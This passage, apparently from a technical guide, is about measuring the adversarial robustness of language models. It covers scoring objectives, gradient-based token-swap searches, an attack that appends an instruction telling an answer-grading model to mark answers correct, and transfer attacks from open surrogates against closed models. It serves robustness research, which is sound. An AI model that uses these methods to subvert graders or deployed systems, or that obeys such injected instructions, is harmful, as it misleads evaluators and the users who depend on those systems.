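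The ranking reverses for a system that samples each answer in proportion to its probability. B started at 0.80, so the first rewording raises the share of wrong answers from 20% to 60%, and the second only to 52%. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) makes a similar point about image classifiers that use randomness as a defence. One misclassification is not enough to defeat such a classifier, so it helps to push its confidence in the correct class as low as possible.

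Three quantities are therefore worth separating. With $z_v$ for the logit of answer $v$ and $P$ for the label probability, they are

$$\log P = z_y - \log \sum_{v} e^{z_v} \qquad \log\frac{P}{1-P} = z_y - \log \sum_{v \neq y} e^{z_v} \qquad \text{margin} = z_y - \max_{v \neq y} z_v$$

The log-odds compares the label with all the other labels combined. The margin compares it with only the strongest other label, and the model's answer changes when the margin falls below zero.

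*MMA Training* (2018), a paper on training robust classifiers, uses the log-odds as a smooth stand-in for the margin. The log-odds never exceed the margin, and with four options they are at most log 3 (about 1.10) below it. The rewording that left B at 0.40 has this maximum gap, with log-odds of −0.41 and a margin of 0.69. Because the margin is positive, B is still the model's top answer, and the negative log-odds do not indicate an error.

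### Near certainty

The log-odds increase with the log-probability, so for a single input both rank candidates in the same order, but with very different spacing. If the label's logit changes slightly and the other logits stay fixed, the log-probability changes by $1-P$ times as much, where $P$ is the label's probability. At $P = 0.9999$, that is one ten-thousandth of the change in the logit.

| Label probability | Log-probability | Log-odds |
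|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | −0.0001 | 9.21 |
| 0.999 | −0.0010 | 6.91 |
| 0.99 | −0.0101 | 4.60 |
| 0.90 | −0.1054 | 2.20 |
| 0.50 | −0.6931 | 0.00 |

A perturbation that lowers the label's probability from 0.9999 to 0.999 lowers its log-probability by only 0.0009, but it lowers the log-odds by 2.3, a quarter of the distance to even odds. If the software rounds log-probabilities to two decimal places, both values become zero, and a search that keeps only improvements discards the perturbation. If identical requests return log-probabilities that differ by 0.001, the result of comparing the original and perturbed texts is close to random.

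Converting a rounded value to log-odds can't restore what the rounding removed. A tester who has the logits can compute the log-odds or the margin from them directly. Otherwise, it is better to track the rival's log-probability, if the interface returns it. If C rises from 0.00008 to 0.0008 while B falls from 0.9999 to 0.999, C's log-probability goes from −9.43 to −7.13, a change that survives any ordinary rounding.

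Attacks that follow gradients have run into this problem in image classification. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes a case in which an attack on the label's log-probability succeeded 8.5% of the time and an attack on the margin succeeded more than 32% of the time. Their success rates usually differ by a few percentage points at most. In this case the attack did not rescale its gradients, and when the classifier was confident, the gradient of the log-probability was often 0.00001 or smaller. The margin's gradient varied by only about a factor of ten. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from numerical scale rather than a deeper advantage of the margin. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness* adds that with finite arithmetic the tiny gradient can become exactly zero, which leaves the attack with no direction to follow.

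One drawback of the margin is that its gradient jumps whenever a different wrong answer becomes the strongest rival, and *MMA Training* reports that this made training unstable. A word-swapping search that only compares finished candidates avoids this problem because it uses no gradients. For that kind of search, the margin is the better guide when the model gives its top answer, and the label probability is better when the model samples its answer.

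The objective also affects which errors turn up, and a search that rewards one wrong reply will mostly find that reply. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026) reworded questions that models had to answer from a supplied document. One of their searches raised the probability of a single fixed reply, "Unable to answer", for every question. In 56.4% of its successes, the model refused, hedged or said it had too little information. They ran another version on closed models, guided by a judge's score for the answer itself, and 22.7% of its successes were of this kind. The models differed too, so the objective may not explain the whole difference.

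### Models that reason before they answer

Everything above assumes that the model has one label probability for each input. A model that writes a reasoning trace first does not have one that a tester can read off. Its overall probability of giving the label is a sum over every trace $r$ it might write:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, r)$$

The first factor is the probability that the model writes that trace, and the second is the probability of the label given that trace. There are too many possible traces to sum over, so the tester has to run the model several times and average.

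Suppose the tester runs the four-option question ten times and reads the probability of B after each trace. It is 0.99 in seven runs and 0.01 in the other three. The estimate is (7 × 0.99 + 3 × 0.01) / 10 = 0.696, though no single run gives a value near this. The average has to be over probabilities. Averaging the ten log-probabilities instead gives −1.39, which corresponds to a probability of 0.25.

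Single readings would badly mislead a search. If a substitution has no effect and the tester reads the label probability once before it and once after, there is still a 21% chance (0.7 × 0.3) that the reading falls from 0.99 to 0.01. Among 40 useless substitutes run once each, about 12 would seem to destroy the model's confidence, and the search would keep one of them. Even with ten runs per candidate, the standard error is about 0.14, so detecting a perturbation that lowers the true probability by 0.05 would take many more runs.

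Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, tested which of the two factors a perturbation acts on. They had Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, write traces for maths problems with and without a short prefix, then swapped the traces. With its own traces, the model solved 70.67% of the original problems and 32.33% of the perturbed ones. Accuracy was 70.33% on the perturbed problems with the original traces, and 35.33% on the original problems with the perturbed traces. Nearly all of the damage was in the first factor, because the prefix led the model to write worse traces and the answer followed from the trace.

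That pattern may not hold everywhere. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) examines models that a user keeps challenging over several turns, and reports final answers that depart from what the trace concluded. Repeated pushback is a different test from a reworded question, but this result means a tester can't assume that a correct trace guarantees a correct answer. A model's confidence after a long trace may not help much either. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026), Li, Krishnan and Padman studied nine reasoning models under similar pressure and found that extended traces made them overconfident. A defence that relied on the model's confidence worked better with random confidence values than with the real ones.

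### Perturbations against reasoning models

Chen, Li and colleagues compared models that write out their reasoning with latent reasoning models, which do the intermediate work in about ten internal vectors instead of text. With full access to the weights, they searched for prefixes of three or five tokens that maximised the probability of a chosen wrong answer minus the probability of the correct one. They drew 100 to 300 problems from each of three sets of maths word problems, and they ran each attack three times. These are the accuracies on two of the sets, with five-token prefixes:

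| Model | Reasoning | GSM8K before | GSM8K after | MultiArith before | MultiArith after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | written | 77.33% | 61.44% | 98.00% | 95.00% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | written | 40.67% | 25.33% | 61.00% | 42.67% |
| CODI | latent | 56.00% | 3.89% | 98.00% | 7.00% |
| SIM-CoT | latent | 42.67% | 0.89% | 93.00% | 1.33% |

The models that write out their reasoning held up far better. Chen, Li and colleagues suggest that a longer trace gives the model chances to revisit an early mistake. Another possible reason, based on the formula above, is that a written trace puts many sampled tokens between the prefix and the answer, which makes a probability difference harder to optimise. A search may then fail because its signal is poor, even if the model is fragile.

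A second test gives evidence of real robustness because it used no optimisation. The same researchers placed irrelevant sentences containing numbers before each problem, drawn from a fixed pool, and counted a problem as solved only if the model got it right with every sentence. The models with written reasoning again kept much more of their accuracy than those without it. All of these models are small, at around one billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence of how a frontier reasoning model would respond.

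The swap test gave mixed results for latent models. CODI solved 2.67% of the perturbed problems with the latent steps it produced for them, and restoring the steps from the original problems raised this only to 25.67%. For RoT, restoring the original steps made almost no difference (0.67% against 1.00%). In models like RoT, the prefix affects the answer without going through the reasoning.

Attacks on larger reasoning models have mostly used the models' answers instead of probabilities. *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) used one language model to add distracting text to maths problems and another to check whether the answer was wrong. Because reasoning models are slow and expensive to query, the search ran on DeepSeek V3, a cheaper model that answers without a long reasoning trace. It succeeded on 574 of the 1,618 problems that V3 had solved, and 114 of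 those altered problems also led to wrong answers from DeepSeek R1, the reasoning model built on V3.

From these they took three sentences that could follow any problem, such as "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives", and tried them on 225 new problems. R1's combined error rate was 4.50%, against 1.50% without the sentences, and a smaller model distilled from R1 reached 8.00%, about 2.8 times its baseline. The combined rate counts an attack as successful if any of the three sentences works, so the attack appears to get three tries and the baseline only one. Three independent tries at 1.5% would produce at least one error about 4.4% of the time even if the sentences had no effect. The rates for individual sentences are a better measure, and for R1 they were 1.7, 1.0 and 2.0 times the baseline. The effect is therefore probably real for some sentences, but much smaller than the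 threefold increase in the combined rate.

The added sentences also lengthened the responses. Replies were more than 1.5 times their original length in 28.0% of cases for R1 and 26.4% for OpenAI's o1. A tester who looks only at the label probability would miss this increase.

*Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on chain-of-thought answers from open models, which adds typos to the important words of a question and keeps the edit most likely to succeed. The resulting questions also lowered the accuracy of much larger closed models. Distractors can lower accuracy without any search. On Bangla maths problems with irrelevant details added, *DAGGER* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by 14.2 to 19.9 percentage points for reasoning models and by up to 40.7 for ordinary models given five worked examples. The reasoning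 models used about five times as many tokens.

### When the correct answer has changed

A search for the lowest label probability tends to select altered texts whose correct label has changed. For example, replacing "Perfect" with a word such as "Adequate" in the review "Perfect performance by the actor" makes it lukewarm, so a good classifier should become much less sure that it is positive. The search keeps the substitute because it lowers the probability more than any other candidate.

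As models improve, a larger share of the apparent successes are texts the model answered correctly. Suppose that 5% of the altered texts a search tries have a new correct answer, which the model gives. If the model gets 5% of the other texts wrong, where the correct answer is unchanged, about half of the apparent successes are not errors. If the model improves until it gets only 1% of those texts wrong, that share rises to 84%.

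The largest early check was a benchmark, AdvGLUE. To build it, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021, *Adversarial GLUE*) ran 14 attack methods on five standard language tasks. They discarded any text that did not fool all three of their classifiers, and any word-level change that altered more than 15% of the words. Five crowd workers then labelled each remaining text, which was kept if at least four of them chose the original label. The table shows what happened to every 100 successful attacks, averaged over five word-level methods that include TextFooler and BERT-ATTACK.

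| Task | Removed before people saw them | Workers did not agree | Workers agreed on a different label | Kept | Share rejected by workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film-review sentiment) | 77.6 | 8.1 | 3.9 | 10.4 | 53% |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 80.8 | 8.6 | 5.0 | 5.6 | 71% |
| RTE (the same, with two labels) | 77.4 | 7.1 | 5.9 | 9.5 | 58% |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 82.1 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 5.4 | 70% |
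| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 84.7 | 5.7 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 68% |

Wang and colleagues say that around 90% of the adversarial examples are invalid or ambiguous, which overstates the problem. Most of the rejected texts were rejected because they failed to fool a second classifier or changed too many words, and neither makes the original label wrong. The relevant figures are in the last column, which shows that people rejected between half and just over two thirds of the texts they read. Some of that is ordinary human disagreement. On unaltered texts, the workers' majority vote matched the official label 95% of the time for SST-2 but only 85% for MNLI.

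On SST-2, workers rejected about 63% of the texts they saw from TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms, and about 22% of those from TextBugger, which mostly adds typos. Readers still recognize "bubble" when it is misspelled, but a synonym often shifts the tone that the label depends on.

Later studies with human readers found the same problem to varying degrees. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) asked 378 adults to label sentences from nine attacks. They gave the official label to 71.86% of the altered texts, compared with 88.78% of the originals, and for two of the attacks they did little better than guessing. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), crowd workers tended to disagree that the substitutions preserved meaning. This held for every attack tested, whether or not they saw the surrounding text.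 People did no better when they wrote such examples themselves. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), only 58% of the human-written examples that fooled a classifier kept their intended sentiment.

Researchers who check their own attacks tend to report fewer changes to the correct label. In *TextHacker* (2022), 20 volunteers labeled 20 altered film reviews, and 84.5% of their labels matched the original. In *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020), people were only 2% less accurate on 100 altered IMDB reviews than on the originals. Both samples are small. IMDB reviews are also long, so a few changed words rarely reverse the overall verdict. Both results could be accurate for those attacks, but a tester can't infer much from them about short questions.

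### Models as judges

Human checks are slow, so recent work often uses a language model to judge whether the altered text still means the same. Sharma and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if a model judged that the original and altered questions implied each other. Under that rule, a search that swapped synonyms succeeded on at most 10.7% of the questions a model had first answered faithfully, and on none for several models. A search that had a language model rewrite the whole question succeeded on 14.6% to 60.7%. These tasks differ from those of the BERT classifiers in the previous section, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they fit the view that loose checks inflated the success rates of word-swapping.

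Two people then reviewed 150 of the examples. Their agreement with the judge on whether the meaning was the same had Cohen's kappa values of 0.680 and 0.639, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Sharma and colleagues consider this substantial agreement, but it leaves a fair number of disputed cases. Their study also focused on smaller models that answer without long reasoning.

Other judges have performed worse. Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, used Llama-3-70B to score similarity during a search, and found on reading the results that it had given high scores to much-shortened texts that kept only fragments of the original. *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023) reports that two OpenAI models rated altered news texts more favourably than people did, though still below the originals. Small changes can also sway a judge,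 because it is itself a model. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) gives an example in which a minimal edit raised a judge's score from 9.3 to 10.0. A search that must satisfy a judge will tend to find texts that the judge gets wrong, for the same reason that it finds texts that the model gets wrong.

The attack on DeepSeek R1 shows the size of the risk. Rajeev and colleagues had a model review each altered problem during the search and send it back if the meaning had changed. When people later examined the altered problems that R1 appeared to get wrong, only 60% had kept their original meaning, and R1's answers were incorrect for about 80% of those. This implies that roughly 55 of the 114 apparent successes were genuine errors.

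Some designs avoid the question by leaving the content of the problem alone. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) scrambles the text of maths problems with fixed rules and tells the model how to undo the change, so the correct answer stays the same. In one of their attacks, Sharma and colleagues kept the original question word for word, added at most three tokens after it, and treated every resulting question as equivalent to the original. Both designs make it much easier to count a wrong answer as an error, but neither shows whether the model would cope with an ordinary paraphrase.

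## What do open weights make possible?

Choosing a single word by averaging the label probability over ten reasoning traces for each of 40 candidates takes 400 runs. A tester who has downloaded the model can do this without paying a provider for each request, and can read numbers that providers rarely return. With the weights, the tester can also estimate the effect of every token swap at once and look for perturbations that might work on a closed model.

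### Exact scores on the tester's own machine

Running the model locally gives the tester the logit of every token in the vocabulary. In the four-option question, the tester can add up the probabilities of "B", " B" and "b", track the probability of C while it is still only 0.00008, and compute the log-odds or the margin directly from the logits.

Local access also gives an exact score for a label that the model would not have written. Suppose the label "entailment" splits into two tokens and the model prefers "neutral". A tester who sees only the probabilities of the generated text never learns the probability of the second token of "entailment". With the weights, the tester appends the whole label to the prompt and runs the model once. The output after the last prompt token gives the probability of the first label token, and the output after the first label token gives the probability of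 the second. Researchers call this teacher forcing because the tester, not the model, supplies each next token.

Teacher forcing also works on reasoning traces. The tester can save a trace, append it to both the original and the altered question, and read the label probability after each. This removes the noise from sampling a new trace every time, but it measures only how the model answers given that trace. The same pass gives the trace's probability given the question, so the tester can check whether the alteration makes the trace less likely.

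Scoring many candidates is fast because a graphics processor can process them in parallel. For example, the model can score the 50 synonyms that TextFooler may try for one word in a single batch. If the altered word comes late in the prompt, the software can also store the computation for the text before it and reuse that for every candidate.

The tester also controls the software and the numerical precision, which can matter for small effects. Many open models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that represents values between 16 and 32 only in steps of 0.125. If B's logit is 20 and a substitute lowers it by 0.05, the stored value stays at 20. Computing the last layer in 32-bit arithmetic largely avoids this. A compressed 4-bit copy of the same model can give different probabilities, so a result applies to one set of weights at one precision. Anyone with the same files and settings can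 repeat the test exactly, whereas a provider may change a model without changing its name.

### Estimating every swap at once

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 60-token question has about six million possible single-token swaps. Scoring each one exactly takes six million passes through the model, too many even for a local machine. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) showed how to estimate the effect of all of them from one forward pass, which computes the model's output, and one backward pass, which computes gradients.

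A language model starts by replacing each token with its embedding, a list of numbers from a fixed table. The forward pass turns these embeddings into a label log-probability. The backward pass then calculates how fast that log-probability would change if each number in each embedding moved slightly. For position $i$, these rates form the gradient $g_i$. Replacing token $a$ with token $b$ moves the embedding from $e_a$ to $e_b$, so the estimated change is

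$$\widehat{\Delta}_{i,\,a \to b} = (e_b - e_a)^{\top} g_i \qquad \text{where} \qquad g_i = \nabla_{e_i} \log P(y \mid x)$$

The swap with the most negative value should lower the label's log-probability the most. Ebrahimi and colleagues wrote the formula in terms of the model's loss, which for a classifier is the negative of this log-probability, so they looked for the largest increase in loss.

Take the four-option question again, with B at 0.80, and suppose that embeddings have only two numbers. The current word has the embedding (1.0, 0.5) and the gradient is (0.4, −0.2). The three substitutes from the earlier example then come out as follows:

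| Candidate | Embedding | Estimated change in log-probability | Estimated label probability | Exact label probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| substitute 1 | (1.1, 0.3) | +0.08 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| substitute 2 | (0.2, 0.9) | −0.40 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| substitute 3 | (−0.5, 1.0) | −0.70 | 0.40 | 0.78 |

The estimate ranks substitute 3 first, although it barely affects the model. If the tester runs the model on the two candidates with the best estimates, substitute 2 does better and the search keeps it. The tester never tries substitute 1, because its estimate has the wrong sign.

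Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) used this two-stage procedure in *AutoPrompt*. They kept the 10 to 100 tokens with the best estimates, then ran the model once on each. Computing the estimates for one position takes roughly as much computation as one forward and one backward pass, so most of the computation goes to the exact scoring. They wanted to make a model more accurate, so they looked for tokens that increased the label probability. *PromptAttack* (2022) instead chose the tokens with the lowest estimates, to make the true label less likely.

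### Why the estimate needs checking

A gradient describes the effect of a very small change. An attacker can change an image this gradually, making a pixel slightly brighter and then recomputing the gradient. A token swap jumps directly from one embedding to another, often far away, with no tokens in between. The log-probability may curve or even reverse direction over that distance, but the gradient estimate assumes it changes in a straight line. For example, if B starts at a log-probability of −0.223, an estimated change of +0.40 gives an impossible probability of 1.19.

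Each estimate also assumes that every other token stays the same. Two swaps that look good separately may cancel each other out, so Ebrahimi and colleagues recomputed the gradient after each change and used beam search to find changes that worked well together.

In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) measured how noisy the estimate is. Their goal was to find text that strongly activates a chosen internal feature of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, not to attack a classifier. For each feature, they drew 64 swaps from the 1,024 tokens with the best estimates and recorded which ones helped. A token near the top of this ranking was hardly more likely to help than one near the bottom, but the largest gains were concentrated near the top. They also drew swaps from the model's predictions of likely text. Many of these helped although the gradient had ranked them poorly, and those ranked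 lowest were mostly punctuation and formatting tokens.

The estimate may be more reliable for a label probability, which usually changes at least a little with any change in the text, than for internal features that respond only to one particular token. Still, the result supports drawing candidates from a long list and scoring many of them exactly. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the gradient with a prediction of it that takes less compute. This works because the search still uses the exact score to choose which token to keep.

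How much a gradient helps depends on how many swaps the constraints permit. Ebrahimi and colleagues first attacked a character-level news classifier, changing at most 10% of the characters. More than 90% of the attacks made the classifier give a wrong answer with at least 0.9 confidence. In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" turned a 57% prediction of "World" into a 95% prediction of "Sci/Tech". People labelled the altered items almost as accurately as the originals (median accuracy of 85.71% against 87.49%).

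The researchers then attacked a word-based sentiment classifier, allowing only substitutes with the same part of speech and a similar meaning. They found adversarial examples with one or two swaps for only 2% of the sentences it had classified correctly. At the rate Berger and colleagues found under strict constraints, a 20-word sentence has only about 14 permitted substitutes. A tester can compute exact scores for all 14 in one batch, so a gradient would save almost nothing.

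### Aiming at a chosen grade

Gradients are more useful when the attacker may add arbitrary tokens. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *GradingAttack*, studied language models that mark students' short answers as correct or incorrect. They added 20 tokens to the end of the grading prompt and searched for the ones that made a chosen grade most likely. The quantity to minimise was

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(r_{\text{target}} \mid x')$$

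where $r_{\text{target}}$ is the chosen grade and $x'$ is the prompt with the added tokens. This is a targeted attack. With only two grades, raising the probability of the wrong one is nearly the same as lowering the probability of the right one. But an attack that only lowered the right grade could also succeed by making the model write something that is not a grade.

The search used Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a 2023 method from research on safety training. In each round, GCG uses the gradient to propose single-token swaps, scores a sample of them exactly and keeps the best. Li, Zhou and colleagues allowed up to 500 rounds per attack. Their experiments ran for at least 300 hours in total on a cluster of 32 high-end graphics processors, so testing can still take a lot of compute even with open weights.

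The researchers tested seven open models on five datasets. In four of the datasets, 42 other language models wrote the student answers. The gradient search's average success rate ranged from 15.3% to 27.5% across datasets. Rates for individual models varied much more, from 1.6% for Qwen2.5-7B on Chinese university entrance questions to 53.7% for Mistral-7B-Instruct on primary-school maths. The researchers define the success rate as the share of replies that contain the chosen grade. This includes answers the model would have misgraded anyway, so these figures are not attack success rates in the sense used so far.

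A fixed sentence telling the model to pretend that the answer was correct had higher average success rates than the gradient search, between 38.4% and 49.0%, and used no gradients. The difference was largest for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. On the university entrance questions, the gradient search succeeded 3.5% of the time and the fixed sentence 98.9%. A tester who had run only the gradient search would have concluded that this model was one of the most robust. The two attacks may expose different weaknesses. A model that obeys an instruction in its grading prompt may have judged the answer accurately and then followed the instruction, whereas a string of 20 strange tokens gives it no instruction to follow.

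### Transfer from open image models

None of these methods works directly on a closed model, because it returns no gradients. But an attacker can search for a perturbation on an open surrogate model and then send it to the closed one. This is called a transfer attack, and it requires only the closed model's answer.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, measured how well this works for images. They used 57 photographs that all ten of their models recognised correctly. Their surrogates were three sizes of CLIP, an open model trained to match pictures with captions. The attack could change each colour value by up to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255. They asked each model whether the picture contained the object, and counted "no" as a success.

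| Model | Transfer success rate | Images out of 57 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 92.9% | 53 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct | 75.5% | 43 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71.9% | 41 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct | 68.4% | 39 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct | 66.6% | 38 |
| Llama-3.2-90B-Vision | 63.2% | 36 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 57.9% | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 49.1% | 28 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 35.1% | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31.6% | 18 |

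Claude Haiku 3.5 and Claude Opus 4 differ by two images out of only 57, which means little. The difference between GPT-4o mini and Claude Opus 4 is too large to be chance, since their 95% confidence intervals, roughly 83% to 97% and 21% to 45%, don't overlap.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's models use an image encoder very similar to the open CLIP models. An image encoder turns a picture into numbers that the language model reads. If two encoders are alike, a change to a picture that misleads one will probably mislead the other. The language model then receives a false description, however well it reasons. This explanation is plausible, but they inferred it from the success rates and could not inspect the closed models.

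Transfer attacks have since improved, so the low rates for Claude may depend partly on the attack. In *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) used three CLIP encoders and two other open vision models as surrogates, and limited the change to 16 steps, half of what Zhang and colleagues allowed. Their attack was targeted, so the model had to describe the picture as if it were a different, chosen picture. A separate language model judged success by comparing the tested model's descriptions of the altered and chosen pictures. Across 1,000 image pairs and twelve models, including Claude 4.6 and Claude 4.7, the attack consistently transferred better than seven earlier ones. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) also used only public CLIP models. When shown a portrait next to a perturbed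 copy of it, Claude Opus 4.6 said they were two different people.

Transfer can also give a search a better starting point. On the open models, Zhang and colleagues ran a search that made random changes to the image and used log-probabilities to decide which to keep, with a limit of 1,000 queries. For Llama-3.2-90B-Vision, the search alone succeeded on 10.5% of the images, transfer alone on 63.2%, and the search started from the transferred images on 80.7%. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, the search alone succeeded on 93.0%, compared with 66.6% for transfer. An attack that fails with full access to the probabilities may therefore have had a bad starting point, so its failure is weak evidence that the model is robust.

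### Transfer between text models

Text perturbations transfer less easily, probably because the surrogate's gradient poorly predicts the effect of swapping tokens and because two language models may not share a component comparable to a common image encoder. Tokenization is another obstacle. A tester can feed token IDs directly into a local model, but a closed service receives text and tokenizes it itself, so a string tuned token by token may be split into different tokens.

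Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, got around the mismatch between models by training a surrogate to imitate the closed one. They asked the closed model to label 50 texts, sorted the texts and labels into three groups by meaning, and trained a small classifier to predict the group. For each new text, they picked the group furthest from it in meaning and swapped in synonyms that raised the surrogate's probability for that group. This is the ranked search described earlier, aimed at a chosen wrong answer and run entirely on the surrogate. They then had the closed model label either the best altered text or the best five, counting the attack as successful if any of the five worked.

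| Dataset | Model | Success, one query | Success, five queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion (six emotions) | GPT-4o | 40.8% | 63.7% |
| Emotion (six emotions) | GPT-4.1 | 50.3% | 75.2% |
| SST5 (five grades of sentiment) | GPT-4o | 32.0% | 56.1% |
| SST5 (five grades of sentiment) | GPT-4.1 | 50.8% | 80.7% |

In the same tests, Formento and colleagues' attack, which queries the closed model throughout its search, succeeded 55.6% to 66.8% of the time with 12 to 17 queries per text, so training the surrogate seems to save many queries. But the success rates probably overstate the number of real errors. An attack succeeds if the label changes, so changing a review's label from "positive" to "very positive" counts, even though people might disagree about which label was right.

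When Wang, Liang and colleagues replaced the small classifier with Claude as the surrogate, the success rate fell by 22.95% on average. Claude is more capable but was a worse surrogate, perhaps because it had not learned how the target assigns labels. It also returns no probabilities, which may have given the search less information.

Other transfer rates for text are lower. The attack on DeepSeek R1 in the previous section was also a transfer attack, because the search ran on DeepSeek V3. Only about 20% of the altered problems that defeated V3 also appeared to defeat R1. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) studied a different task, making AI agents follow planted instructions. It found that text tuned on a small Qwen model succeeded about 25% to 36% of the time on other Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

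A low transfer rate could mean either that the closed model is robust or that the surrogate was a poor match. Using several surrogates reduces the risk of finding an attack that exploits a quirk of just one. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* gives an objective that combines the losses of several models, with optional weights. For an untargeted attack, the tester can minimise the sum of the label's log-probabilities, but one very weak surrogate can dominate that sum. For example, if the label starts at 0.80 on two surrogates, one rewording might lower it to 0.30 on the first surrogate and leave it at 0.80 on the second, while another lowers it to 0.50 on both. The sums are −1.427 and −1.386, so the search keeps the first rewording, which works on only one model. Minimising the highest label probability across the surrogates instead selects the second rewording (0.50 against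 0.80), which seems more likely to transfer.

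## Which closed models return log-probabilities now?

As of December 2026, few closed models return log-probabilities. OpenAI returns them for some older models, Google has stopped returning them from Gemini 3 onwards, and Anthropic returns none. A tester needs the model's label probability to run the word-by-word search on the closed model itself, whereas a transfer attack needs only the model's answers.

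Much of the table below relies on developers' reports from the providers' forums, because the providers' documentation rarely states which models return log-probabilities. Many of these reports are undated, and the provider may since have changed the behavior they describe. "Inferred" marks a conclusion that neither the documentation nor the forum reports state directly.

| Provider and models | Log-probabilities | Top tokens per position | Conditions | Evidence |
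|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | yes | up to 20 | output tokens only | official reference, 2026; forum |
| OpenAI: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | probably yes | up to 20 | output tokens only | official reference, 2026; inferred |
| OpenAI: o-series, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini | no | none | | forum, undated |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.1 | yes | at least 5 | reasoning off | forum, by May 2026 |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex | partly | 1 | reasoning off | forum, by May 2026 |
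| OpenAI: GPT-5.4 | yes, after earlier faults | 20 | reasoning off | forum, by May 2026 |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | unclear | | | |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | probably no | none | reasoning always on | official guide, late 2026; inferred |
| Google: Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | yes, while still available | 1 to 20 | Google Cloud only | official, July 2025; forum, August 2026 |
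| Google: Gemini 3.x | no | none | | forum, August 2026 |
| Google: Gemini 4 | probably no | none | | release notes, November 2026; inferred |
| Anthropic: all Claude models | no | none | | official page, late 2026 |

The table does not cover xAI, DeepSeek or Mistral, so a tester who wants to use their services has to check their current references.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference for the older of its two interfaces, describes one setting that turns on log-probabilities for the output tokens and another that requests up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. The interface sometimes returns fewer than requested.

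OpenAI warns that support for its settings differs by model, particularly for newer reasoning models, but its descriptions of these two settings don't name the models that accept them. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, an undated forum thread, a developer reports using log-probabilities from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to estimate how far to trust an answer, and having to stop after switching to GPT-5 mini. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini also answer without a reasoning trace, so they probably return log-probabilities too. OpenAI lists no shutdown date for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or their mini versions.

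A developer replied in the same thread that no reasoning model has returned log-probabilities since o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024. The developer also claimed that OpenAI hides special tokens in the log-probabilities it returns and masks the probability of any token sampled from below the top 20. This is one developer's account, not documented policy.

The position changed somewhat with GPT-5.1, which can answer with reasoning turned off. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a forum thread from May 2026 or earlier, a developer found that requests to GPT-5.2 had begun to end in a server error after working until a few days before. Another developer then tried several kinds of request on four models through OpenAI's newer interface, called Responses:

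| Request | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| log-probabilities, no number of top tokens | works | works |
| number of top tokens only | normal reply, no log-probabilities | normal reply, no log-probabilities |
| log-probabilities and 1 top token | works | works |
| log-probabilities and 2 or more top tokens | works up to 5 | server error |

According to another post in the thread, the first kind of request returns the log-probability of the chosen token and an empty list of alternatives. A later post reports that GPT-5.4 had begun to return 20 top tokens, but GPT-5.4 mini still failed on the same request.

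These errors look more like faults than deliberate restrictions. When OpenAI refuses a request for log-probabilities, it sends a specific message, such as "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", but these requests returned a general server error and a suggestion to retry. Testers who get this error should try requesting fewer top tokens before concluding that the model doesn't return log-probabilities.

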